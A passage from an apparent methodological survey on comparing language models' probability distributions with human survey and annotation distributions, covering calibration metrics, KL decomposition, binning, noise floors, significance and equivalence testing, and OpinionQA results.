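In the education example, Model A has a DistCE of 0.18 and an EntCE of +0.36 bits, while Model B has a DistCE of 0.10 and an EntCE of −0.41 bits. Both rank the options correctly. Model C has an EntCE of exactly zero, but its DistCE is 0.24 and its ranking is wrong, so a good EntCE means little without the DistCE and the ranking.

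The researchers used these measures to examine temperature scaling, the standard fix for a miscalibrated model. It applies the same temperature to every prediction. They used a temperature of 2.0, which flattens the predictions.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| DistCE, average | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
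| EntCE, average size | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Scaling removed most of the ECE but brought the model only slightly closer to people. Accuracy and RankCS did not change, because dividing every logit by the same number preserves their order. The average signed EntCE went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. Scaling led to fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones, because it flattened the model's answer distributions even on items where people agreed.

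Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves, to give temperature scaling its best chance. They picked the temperature with the lowest ECE. One chosen to minimise DistCE might have done somewhat better, but would still have fallen far short of a realistic target. They set that target by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and using the vote shares as the prediction. RoBERTa's largest errors, with or without scaling, were far higher than this sample's. The comparison slightly favours the sample, because its votes are among the 100 used to score it.

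Average EntCE also can't show whether a model is uncertain about the items people disagree on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore reports both how well a model's uncertainty correlates with people's across items and how far apart the distributions are. A model that showed half the human variance on every item would have a perfect correlation but badly underestimate disagreement.

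### Is DistCE a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues say that DistCE has an advantage over ECE because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts. This is correct if the human shares are known, because total variation is zero only for an exact match, but it is false if the score is computed from individual votes, the setting for which statisticians define proper scoring rules.

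Total variation is half the Manhattan distance, so it shares that measure's weakness when items have few labels. With a single respondent to the education question, the distance between the forecast and the answer is 1 − q, where q is the probability that the forecast gave to the chosen option. Averaged over respondents, it is

1 − Σ pₖqₖ.

Reporting the true shares of 54, 34, 8 and 4% gives an expected total variation distance of 0.58 from a single vote. Putting 100% on "a top priority" gives a better score, 0.46. Because the expected distance is linear in the forecast, moving probability from any other option to the most popular one always lowers it. Scoring against single votes this way therefore rewards the same majority-default behaviour that researchers want to detect.

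No adjustment to the scoring rule can fix this. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) proved that no proper scoring rule has total variation as its penalty for misreporting. The penalty is how much the expected score worsens when a forecaster reports q but the truth is p. For log loss it is KL divergence, and for squared error it is squared distance. Halving a small error cuts either of these penalties to about a quarter, but it only halves total variation. They also show that a proper rule can have a penalty that shrinks only in proportion to the error for exceptional forecasts q, but not for all forecasts.

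The mistake matters little on ChaosNLI. With 100 votes on a two-option question, the forecast with the best expected distance is within one percentage point of the truth. The mistake matters more on datasets such as ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to chatbots, where most items have only two or three labels. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* still reports DistCE on ConvAbuse.

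### Calibration to individual answers

ECE gives sensible results if researchers check the model's top option against one particular person's answer instead of the majority label. Among respondents for whom the model gives its top option probability p, a fraction p should choose that option. The oracle's calibration error is then zero, because 60% of respondents choose an option to which it assigns 60%.

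This requirement is weaker than calibration to human uncertainty because it applies to groups of predictions rather than to each item. If an average of 37% of people answer yes across all the questions, a model that predicts 37% for every question is perfectly calibrated, even if almost no one answers yes to some questions and almost everyone does to others.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found that GPT-2 was well calibrated but matched people's guesses poorly. They used a collection of English passages in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points. GPT-2 had an ECE of only 0.02 against the word that the passage actually contained, which is in effect one more person's answer. But its average total variation from the guessers was 0.64. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42, much of which must be chance, since each half had about 20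 guesses spread over many possible words. Ilia and Aziz estimated that they would have to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring its average down to 0.42.

The problem with majority labels also appears in the same data. The human shares had an ECE of 0.60 when scored against the most common human guess, higher than GPT-2's 0.20 and ChatGPT's 0.37. ChatGPT's total variation distance from people was 0.76, which was larger than GPT-2's.

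The largest of these tests of calibration to individuals used census records instead of opinions. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) released folktexts, software that turns rows of US census data into written descriptions. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with identical descriptions can have different incomes, so a calibrated model has to express uncertainty however much it knows. They tested the models on 160,000 people from the 2018 data and computed ECE with ten bins.

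When the researchers read the probabilities of the two answer letters, every model was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.14 and 0.63. Base models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 50%, while models further trained to follow instructions often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, even when the researchers described a person by place of birth and race alone. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, average confidence was 7 percentage points below accuracy in the base version and 22 points above it in the instruction-tuned version. The two versions were equally good at ranking people by income, so the extra training had changed the model's certainty without adding information.

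Asking for a number lowered ECE for most instruction-tuned models. It fell from 0.24 to 0.05 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.21 to 0.11 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral. Results for base models were mixed. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact values may not hold for current ones. But the difference between the two kinds of prompt resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that verbalized percentages were much closer than token probabilities to the spread of human opinions.

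The folktexts results also show that a low ECE can be misleading. Among the language models, the base version of Google's Gemma 2B had the lowest ECE on the letter prompts, at 0.14, but it was also the worst at telling high earners from low earners. Given one of each, it assigned the high earner a higher probability only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000, so answering "50%" for everyone would have given an ECE of 0.13.

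### Splitting KL divergence into two losses

The difference between being calibrated and matching people has an exact form. Let p be the human shares on a question and q the model's probabilities. Take all the questions on which the model gives the same q, and let c be the average human shares over that group. For each option,

ln(p/q) = ln(p/c) + ln(c/q).

Multiply by p, add up the options, and average over the questions. The first part becomes the average of KL(p‖c). In the second part, c and q are the same for every question in the group, so only the weight p varies, and its average is c. That part therefore becomes KL(c‖q), and the result is

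average KL(p‖q) = average KL(c‖q) + average KL(p‖c).

*Beyond calibration* (2022), which credits the split to Kull and Flach (2015), calls the first term on the right the calibration loss and the second the grouping loss. Calibration loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's average answers across the questions where it gives those probabilities. Grouping loss is the added loss from giving the same probabilities to questions that people answer differently. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that the same split works for every proper scoring rule. They illustrate it with two equally common cases, one with a 90% chance of a yes and the other with a 10% chance. The table applies the KL version to three hypothetical models answering two such questions.

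| Model's probabilities of a yes | Calibration loss (nats) | Grouping loss (nats) | Average KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.087 | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |

The model that predicts 50% for both questions is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions don't distinguish between them. Its average KL divergence is ten times that of the model that predicts 80% and 20%, which is miscalibrated.

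Neither loss can be negative, so a low average KL guarantees a low calibration loss. By Pinsker's inequality, if average KL is 0.02 nats, the average total variation between the model's probabilities and the matching human frequencies is at most 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This guarantee covers only calibration to individual answers. The oracle has a KL of zero but an ECE of 0.25 against majority labels. A low calibration loss also doesn't guarantee a low KL, since the model that assigns 50% has no calibration loss but a large KL.

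Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that temperature scaling and similar repairs can reduce only the calibration loss. These methods take the model's probabilities as input and adjust them, so they cannot distinguish questions to which the model assigned the same probabilities. To reduce the grouping loss, researchers have to change the model or give it more information.

In practice, a model's token probabilities almost never repeat exactly. If every question has its own q, then c equals p and the whole divergence counts as calibration loss. Researchers therefore have to group similar predictions, usually in bins, and the split between the two losses depends on how they group them.

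### Bins and the errors they cause

Bins can make calibration error look too small or too large. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. If a model's probabilities are too high in one half of a bin and too low in the other, the two mistakes cancel when researchers average over the bin. For an image classifier that had already been recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed the true error was at least twice that.

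With limited data, chance has the opposite effect and raises ECE. If a bin holds 20 answers and the model's 70% is exactly right, the observed frequency will still differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average, and ECE counts gaps in either direction as error. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the average gap is 0.8 points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 predictions in 15 bins and found that its measured ECE was consistently large.

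More bins therefore reduce the cancelling but increase the noise, and the best number grows with the sample size. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of predictions over bins of equal width. They also tested a debiased estimator from meteorology, which estimates how much of each bin's gap is due to chance and subtracts it. Another measure they tested, their own, keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they used each measure to pick the best of three recalibration methods. They picked the right one three times with standard ECE and seven times with their own measure.

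Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. For yes-or-no questions, their estimator, V-ECE, uses part of the data to predict whether each stated probability is too high or too low. On the rest, it subtracts the stated probability from each outcome and reverses the sign where the probability is predicted to be too high. The average of these signed differences is the estimate. Predicting the wrong direction lowers the average, so chance patterns in the data can't inflate the result as they do with bins. In expectation, V-ECE never exceeds the true error.

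The researchers tested V-ECE on 344 classifiers, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true errors. It recovered 84% of the average absolute error in the typical yes-or-no task and 72% with more options. On yes-or-no tasks, most estimators that learn from the same data they score gave too high a value in 69 to 98% of trials. V-ECE recovered much less of the squared error, 37% on yes-or-no tasks and 30% with more options. All the classifiers worked on tables of data, so nobody yet knows how well V-ECE works on language models' survey answers. The oracle would also still appear miscalibrated if V-ECE were applied to majority labels, because better estimation doesn't correct for the wrong target.

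### Studies with many labels per item

ChaosNLI has enough labels to measure calibration loss and grouping loss separately. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. One version learned from majority labels and another from the share of 100 people who chose each label. A third used label smoothing, which takes a fixed part of the probability, here 30%, and spreads it equally over all the options on every item. The two losses in the table follow from Kohli's breakdown of squared error.

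| Training target | ECE against majority | KL from human shares (nats) | Calibration loss (squared error) | Grouping loss (squared error) | Entropy correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.033 | 0.087 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed majority labels | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.012 | 0.086 | 0.46 |
| Shares of 100 people | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.005 | 0.076 | 0.64 |

The model trained on majority labels scores best on ECE but is the farthest from people on KL. Label smoothing cut the calibration loss by almost two thirds but did not change the grouping loss, because it adds the same uncertainty to every item. It also did not improve the entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is more uncertain on the items that divide people. Only training on the real shares of people's answers improved all three measures. Grouping loss still made up over 90% of that model's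 remaining error, so recalibrating it could not have brought it much closer to people.

The same figures help explain why studies disagree about the value of recalibration. About 70% of the improvement in squared error from training on full shares instead of majority labels came from lower calibration loss, which recalibration could in principle achieve without retraining. But when Kohli applied temperature scaling to the majority-trained model, KL fell only from 0.226 to 0.212. Kohli had fitted the temperature to majority labels, and the model was already roughly calibrated to those labels.

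Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing models with the full distribution of labels. Their main dataset consists of 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five gave the same rating to just 4.1% of the comments. On this dataset and on others covering abuse and irony, the researchers found that adjusting an already trained model's probabilities captured most of the gain from training on the share of raters who chose each label. The adjusted model may still match people poorly, however, because the model trained on those shares may itself be far from them.

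Kohli also studied how many labels per item a model needs to learn from, training on the answers of 3 to 100 people and always testing against all 100. The table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels the model achieved with each number of labels.

| People per training item | Improvement in KL | Improvement in entropy correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
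| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL depends mostly on the majority's share, which can be estimated roughly from a few people's answers. Identifying the items that divide people also requires estimating the smaller shares, which takes more answers. A second dataset, in which at least 58 people judged the safety of each conversation, showed a similar gap with three labels, 90% against 62%. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere.

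Most datasets have far fewer labels per item. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labeled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The study sampled 40 answers per comment from each of four general models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Their average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59 bits, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of comments. The correlation between model and human entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for the general models and 0.47 for RoBERTa.

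Some of this divergence comes from the small number of labels. If a population were evenly split between two emotions, a model that predicted the split exactly would still diverge by about 0.09 bits on average from the label shares of three randomly chosen people. The researchers also oversampled comments on which no two labellers agreed (25% of their sample, compared with 6% of the full dataset), which raises the average. Neither point explains why RoBERTa did so much better on the same comments. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap takes training on such data, not a larger model, but they tested only small and mid-sized models, so their results don't rule out that larger ones would do better.

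Recalibrating each emotion separately reduced the divergence by 12 to 14% for three of the four models but slightly increased it for Qwen3-8B. Qwen had the lowest divergence before recalibration, which the researchers attribute to caution. It chose "neutral" more often than people did, by 16 percentage points, and so avoided large errors on the other emotions. On the second dataset, where people rated sentences from 1 to 5, Qwen again had the smallest average error, and its ratings varied only about half as much as people's. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger average error there, but its ratings followed the differences between sentences more closely.

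## How answer categories and sample size change the number

The education question has four options, but a researcher could just as well report it with two, by merging "a top priority" with "important, but not a top priority" and "a lower priority" with "should not be done". People then split 88% to 12%, Model A 70% to 30%, Model B 98% to 2%, and Model C 88% to 12%, the same as people. Merging the options changes most of the scores even though nobody has given a different answer.

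| Measure | A: four options | A: two | B: four | B: two | C: four | C: two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, people first (nats) | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance, normalised | 0.127 | 0.18 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0 |

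With four answer options, model A is closest to people by KL divergence. With two, model C matches them perfectly, although it still gets the most common of the four original answers wrong.

### Why merging can't raise KL

KL and total variation never rise in the table because merging options transforms the data, and transforming the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) state for every f-divergence in *Fano's inequality for random variables*.

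For KL the proof is short. Suppose a merged option G has a total share of P_G among people and Q_G in the model. Each original ratio pᵢ/qᵢ equals P_G/Q_G times the ratio of the shares within G, so the logarithms add up:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(merged) + Σ P_G × KL(within G).

The terms on the far right can't be negative, so the merged KL can't exceed the original. Those terms measure exactly how much divergence merging removes. All of C's 0.120 nats come from differences within the two pairs. Nearly all of the fall in B's KL comes from the lower pair, where merging hides that B almost never answers "should not be done". Merging the lower pair doesn't change A's KL, because A overuses both options by the same factor.

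Merging answer options cannot increase other f-divergences either, because their penalty function f is convex (it curves upward). The ratio of human share to model share for a merged option is an average of the original ratios, weighted by the model's shares, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The same rule therefore applies to Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and chi-square.

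Merging answer options can raise squared error, and it raises the soft Brier scores of A and B by about two thirds. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte, 2026), a paper on measuring residential segregation, cites a theorem that explains this. Squared error and KL are both Bregman divergences, and with three or more options, KL is the only one that merging can never raise.

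For A, merging answer categories lowers the Wasserstein distance but raises the normalised version. The gaps between running totals are 0.14, 0.18 and 0.06, and merging leaves only the 0.18 gap. The unnormalised distance is the sum of the gaps, which falls from 0.38 to 0.18. Normalising gives the average gap, which rises from about 0.13 to 0.18.

The inequality applies to answers that researchers merge after collecting them. If they ask the question with fewer options, the model may answer differently. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* put OpinionQA questions to models on scales of 2 to 10 points. The models' answers matched human answers substantially worse on two-point scales than on the others, and results were fairly stable from four points upward. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, had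 Qwen3-14B give numbers from 0 to 100, either freely or in steps of ten. The free answers formed a smoother distribution, while those in steps of ten bunched around a few values. Both versions underestimated the human mean.

In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine*, models could not reliably spread probabilities over 10-point scales and produced noisy, unstable distributions. Researchers can reasonably shorten such a scale, but they then have to merge the human answers to match, and the resulting KL is not comparable with one computed on all ten points.

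### Refusals, free text and mixed sets of questions

Researchers often drop "don't know" and "refused" and rescale the remaining shares to 100%. Dropping an option isn't the same as merging it, and it can move KL in either direction. If a is the share of people who gave a substantive answer, the formula above becomes

KL(all options) = KL(answered or not) + a × KL(among those who answered).

Dropping "don't know" as an answer can lower or raise KL divergence. Suppose people split 45–45 with 10% unsure, and a model splits 50–50 and is never unsure. KL is infinite with "don't know" included and zero without it. If instead 80% of people are unsure and 10% choose each of the other two answers, while the model has 80% unsure and a 5–15 split, KL is 0.029 nats with all three options and 0.144 without "don't know". It rises because only the answers on which people and the model differ remain.

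In the answer-format study, models refused in 1.6 to 6.1% of samples. The study counts these refusals as valid answers, comparable to people declining to respond, and describes their direct effect on the distances as modest. If 2% of people decline, as on Pew's God-and-morality question, a model that declines 6.1% of the time gets a KL of 0.02 nats from this difference alone. That is small compared with A's 0.095, but it is the same size as the gap between many pairs of good models.

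Free-text answers need a coder, human or machine, to sort them into categories, and the coder makes mistakes. Suppose people split 80–20 and a model splits 60–40, which gives a KL of 0.092, and the coder puts 10% of answers in the wrong category. If the coder sorts both sets of answers, KL falls to 0.056. The data-processing inequality guarantees that KL cannot rise when both distributions go through the same transformation, even a random one. If people chose from a list and the coder sorts only the model's answers, KL rises to 0.109, though in other cases it could fall. Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison of base models with Pew respondents used this design, so some of the distance they measured may come from the coding.

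Questions with many options can also dominate an average KL. When all respondents give the same answer, a uniform guess has a KL of 0.69 nats on a two-option question and 2.30 nats on a ten-option one. A model may therefore look better on one survey than another only because the first has more yes-or-no questions. Reporting results separately by number of options avoids this.

### The noise floor

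Even a perfect model would not get a KL of zero, because a survey reaches only a sample of the population. The noise floor is the divergence that chance alone produces. To derive it, let p̂ᵢ be the share of n randomly chosen people who pick option i. When the sampling errors are small,

KL ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ.

The expected squared error of a share is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Putting this into the formula cancels the pᵢ below the line and leaves ½ Σ (1 − pᵢ)/n. The shares add up to 1, so with k options the expected KL is about

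(k − 1)/(2n).

With 100 people, this average is 0.015 nats for four options and 0.05 for eleven. It doesn't depend on how people answer, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, give the full distribution. As n grows, n times KL approaches half a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. About 5% of samples of 100 people will therefore exceed 0.039 nats with four options and 0.092 with eleven. So on an eleven-point scale, 100 people from the population itself can score almost as badly as Model A does on the education question.

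Total variation also has a floor, which for the education question is about 0.057 with 100 people and 0.018 with 1,000. Halving this floor takes four times as many people, compared with twice as many for KL's.

If researchers sample the model's answers as well, its sampling error adds to the people's. With m answers from the model, the floor becomes

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m).

With 1,000 respondents and 40 model answers on a four-option question, sampling noise adds 0.039 nats, and all but 0.0015 of that comes from the model's answers. More model answers are usually far cheaper than more respondents, so there is little reason to collect so few. Reading the token probabilities directly removes the model's share of the noise.

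Survey weights raise the floor because the result depends more on a few heavily weighted people. A standard approximation replaces n with (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. In the earlier example of 300 young and 700 old respondents, the 1,000 people count as about 840, and the floor rises by 19%.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the floor. KL is never negative, so chance errors on different questions can't cancel, and the average over 500 four-option questions with 100 respondents each is still about 0.015 for a perfect model. Small groups have higher floors than large ones. For a four-option question, the floor is 0.0015 with 1,000 adults but 0.03 for a group of 50 among them, so a model would seem to represent the group worse than the full sample even if it matched both perfectly. Hu and colleagues restrict the group comparisons in SimBench to five large surveys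 because only these had enough participants for reliable distributions within single groups.

When only people are sampled, researchers can subtract the floor, because it is the same for every model. The log ratio ln(p̂ᵢ/qᵢ) splits into ln(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ), which gives the floor, and ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), whose expected value is exactly the true KL. This correction fails when the model's shares are also estimates.

### Options the model never gives in the sample

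Bu, Zou and colleagues point out in *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) that calculating KL divergence directly from the observed shares gives an estimate with infinite bias, because there is always some chance that the model's sample lacks an option people chose.

They also proved that no other estimator solves the problem in general. Suppose people split 50–50 between two answers, one model gives the second answer once in a million times, and another gives it once in a billion times. A thousand answers sampled from either model will almost certainly not include the second answer, but the KL is 6.2 nats for the first model and 9.7 for the second. Estimating KL from samples therefore requires an assumption about how small the model's probabilities can get.

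Bu and colleagues assume a limit on the ratio of the human share to the model's share of any option. For the usual smoothed estimate to be reliable, the number of people must then be much larger than the number of options, and the number of model answers must be much larger than the number of options times that limit. For Model B the largest ratio is 40, so the estimate needs much more than 4 people and much more than 160 model answers. These are scaling laws for long lists of options, not exact sample sizes, but they show that more samples are needed from a model that neglects some answers than from a survey, often many more. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) independently reached much the same result in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*. They also show that Hellinger distance needs no such limit.

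Their results help with choosing a smoothing constant. Han and colleagues replace a share of zero with 1/n, where n is the number of answers, while Bu and colleagues add a constant to every count and analyse values around one. Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a guarantee for adding exactly one. With k answer options, the expected KL of the true distribution from the smoothed estimate is at most (k − 1)/n, whatever the true distribution is. If a model matched people exactly, its expected KL from 100 answers to a four-option question would therefore be at most 0.03 nats. There is no such guarantee for a constant like 10⁻⁹.

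### Using other people as the baseline

A formula for the noise floor assumes random sampling and small errors. Researchers can avoid both assumptions by measuring how much two groups of people differ. They usually split the respondents at random into halves, compare the halves, and repeat. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this 1,000 times with survey weights to see how closely any prediction could match the ranking of questions in its human results.

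In the study, a model fine-tuned on 2024 data predicted half of the respondents better than the other half did. On a quantity concerning ideology, the model's correlation with that half was 0.47, while the correlation between the two halves was only 0.35. This is possible because each half has a lot of sampling noise, while the model's prediction has none of its own. By the study's correction formulas, a noise-free prediction could reach a correlation of about 0.72 with the full sample, so 0.35 was not an upper limit for the model.

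The same thing happens with KL. The KL between two halves of a sample of n is about 2(k − 1)/n on average, four times the floor for a noise-free model compared with the full sample. With 1,000 respondents and four options, the split-half value is 0.006 and the floor is 0.0015. A model that is as close to the sample as the two halves are to each other may therefore still have a KL well above the floor.

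Unequal sample sizes also distort the score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) held out a fifth of its respondents and scored them as if they were synthetic. They scored about 0.83 on its composite scale, which the study treats as the highest score a perfect model could realistically achieve. But the held-out group had only 53 people, against 100 answers from each model, and smaller samples are noisier, so the highest achievable score for the models is probably above 0.83.

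*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports the model's distance from the human data as a ratio to another human sample's distance, so 1 means the model is as close as other people would be. This distance compares whole sets of answers rather than answers to single questions, but the ratio would work equally well for KL and is much easier to read than a value in nats.

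### Testing whether two distributions are equal

A permutation test shows how large a distance chance would produce in a given dataset. Researchers pool the human and model answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance between the groups each time. If the model answers like people, the real distance should be within the typical range of the shuffled distances.

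*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used 999 such shuffles to measure how well models draw random samples from known distributions, such as the number of faulty parts in a batch. It subtracted the average shuffled Wasserstein distance from the real one and divided by the standard deviation. An ordinary random number generator scored −0.08, close to the ideal of zero, while most models scored above 5. The generator's Jensen-Shannon divergence was still 0.02 because of the noise floor.

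Hong and colleagues used permutation tests to compare GPT-3.5-Turbo's opinions with those of human groups. They asked the model 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA, telling it to answer as a member of a group, such as people from the Northeast. For each question and group, they tested whether the model's answers and the group's could have come from the same distribution, using a statistic like Pearson's chi-squared. At the 5% level, a perfect model would fail on about 25 questions, but GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on at least three quarters of them for every group. It failed more often on questions that divided people more.

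This is strong evidence that the model did not match those groups. But the share of rejections doesn't measure how far off it was, because the same gap is easier to detect in a group with more respondents. Differences in rejection rates between two groups, or two studies, therefore depend on both the size of the gap and the size of the sample.

Abaskohi and colleagues' main score is the percentage of tasks on which a test fails to reject the model's samples, so its dependence on sample size is easy to see.

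| Model | 2 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 95% | 89% | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 88% | 63% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 77% | 34% | 9% | 5% |

The models behave the same way throughout, and only the test's ability to detect a difference changes. Failing to reject equality is therefore evidence of equality only if the sample was large enough to reveal a gap that matters. With 20 people who split 50–50 and 20 answers from a model that splits 70–30, an ordinary test at the 5% level would miss the difference about three times in four.

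Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If people split 50–50 on a question and a model splits 51–49, the KL is 0.0002 nats, which is close enough for any practical purpose. But with 100,000 answers from each, the test would almost always reject equality. With enough data it would reject every real model, because none matches a population exactly.

A better test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the standard procedure for comparing an experiment's effect on people with its effect on a model. Researchers start by assuming that the two effects differ by at least the margin. They then run one test to rule out a model effect that is too high by that much, and another to rule out one that is too low. They conclude that the effects are equivalent only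 if both tests succeed.

Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of showing that two 50–50 splits are within five percentage points of each other, researchers need about 1,700 answers from each side. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can replace human annotators. In simulations, the equivalence version of the test passed a model that was equal to the humans only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

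### How many people a model is worth

The noise floor can also be used to convert a divergence into a number of people. A random sample of n people has an expected KL of about (k − 1)/(2n), so a model with a given KL is about as far from the population as a random sample of (k − 1)/(2 KL) people. This equivalent sample size is roughly 16 people for model A, 12 for C and 9 for B. After the merger to two options, A's falls to about 5, because its KL hardly fell while the expected KL of a small sample is much lower with only two options.

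Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a more careful version for researchers who want to use simulated answers in place of a survey. As researchers take more answers from a model, the confidence interval around the average narrows until it centers on the model's average and misses the human one. The method finds the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still cover the human average on nearly all questions in a set with known results. Dividing this number by a factor that widens the intervals gives the effective human sample size. They proved that in the yes-or-no case this size is inversely proportional to the chi-square divergence on all but the worst questions, and that a version with a different interval has the same relation to KL.

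On 385 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4o had the highest value of eight models, at about 58 people. On mathematics questions for school pupils, all eight were at about 20 or below. The figure of 58 is probably too high, though the comparison between the two subjects is still informative. For these experiments, Huang and colleagues used a conservative interval that is valid for any sample size. Its formula gives GPT-4o an interval that extends at least 0.36 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1, more than twice as far as an ordinary 95% interval for 58 people. Wider intervals allow larger errors, which raises the estimate. The method as applied to OpinionQA also compares only averages, so it would not detect the error if a model gave moderate answers for a polarised population.

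A cruder test gives much lower values. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and counted how often a random sample of people came closer to the population's average than the model did. A sample of one person came closer 47.5% of the time, two people 60.8%, 16 people more than 86% and 128 people 97.6%. By this standard the models were worth between one and two respondents. This result doesn't contradict that of Huang and colleagues, because the models, surveys and prompts differ. But a model's "worth" clearly depends on how researchers define it.

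### What to report with a divergence

A reader can interpret a KL divergence only by knowing its direction, its unit, the final list of options and the number of answers on each side. Researchers should also state how they handled refusals, weights and zeros, and give the noise floor and the score of a uniform guess. For Model A, the statement might read: "KL, people first, 0.095 nats over four options, refusals excluded; 1,000 respondents, equivalent to 840 after weighting; model probabilities read directly, no smoothing; noise floor 0.002, uniform guess 0.356." A study that merges options should also publish the original shares, because readers cannot recover them from the merged ones.

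## Comparisons with public opinion surveys

Two datasets from 2023 established the usual way to compare language models with opinion polls. OpinionQA covers the US public and groups within it, and GlobalOpinionQA covers different countries. Later researchers have reused many of the same questions but changed how they get a distribution from the model and the baseline for its score. Both changes affect how closely the models appear to match people.

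### Whose opinions the first models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls, along with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over. They compared these answers with the token probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Their alignment score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, averaged over the questions. They rejected KL divergence and total variation because these ignore the order of the options.

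Alignment scores can look high even when the match is poor. On the education question, a uniform guess has an alignment of 0.71 and Model A has 0.87. Even a model that always answered "should not be done" would get 0.21. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores with those of people. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other.

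Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, while the answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The workers who supplied OpenAI's feedback resembled the latter groups, so the feedback is a plausible cause of the difference, but comparing existing models can't confirm this. All nine models poorly matched the answers of older people, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

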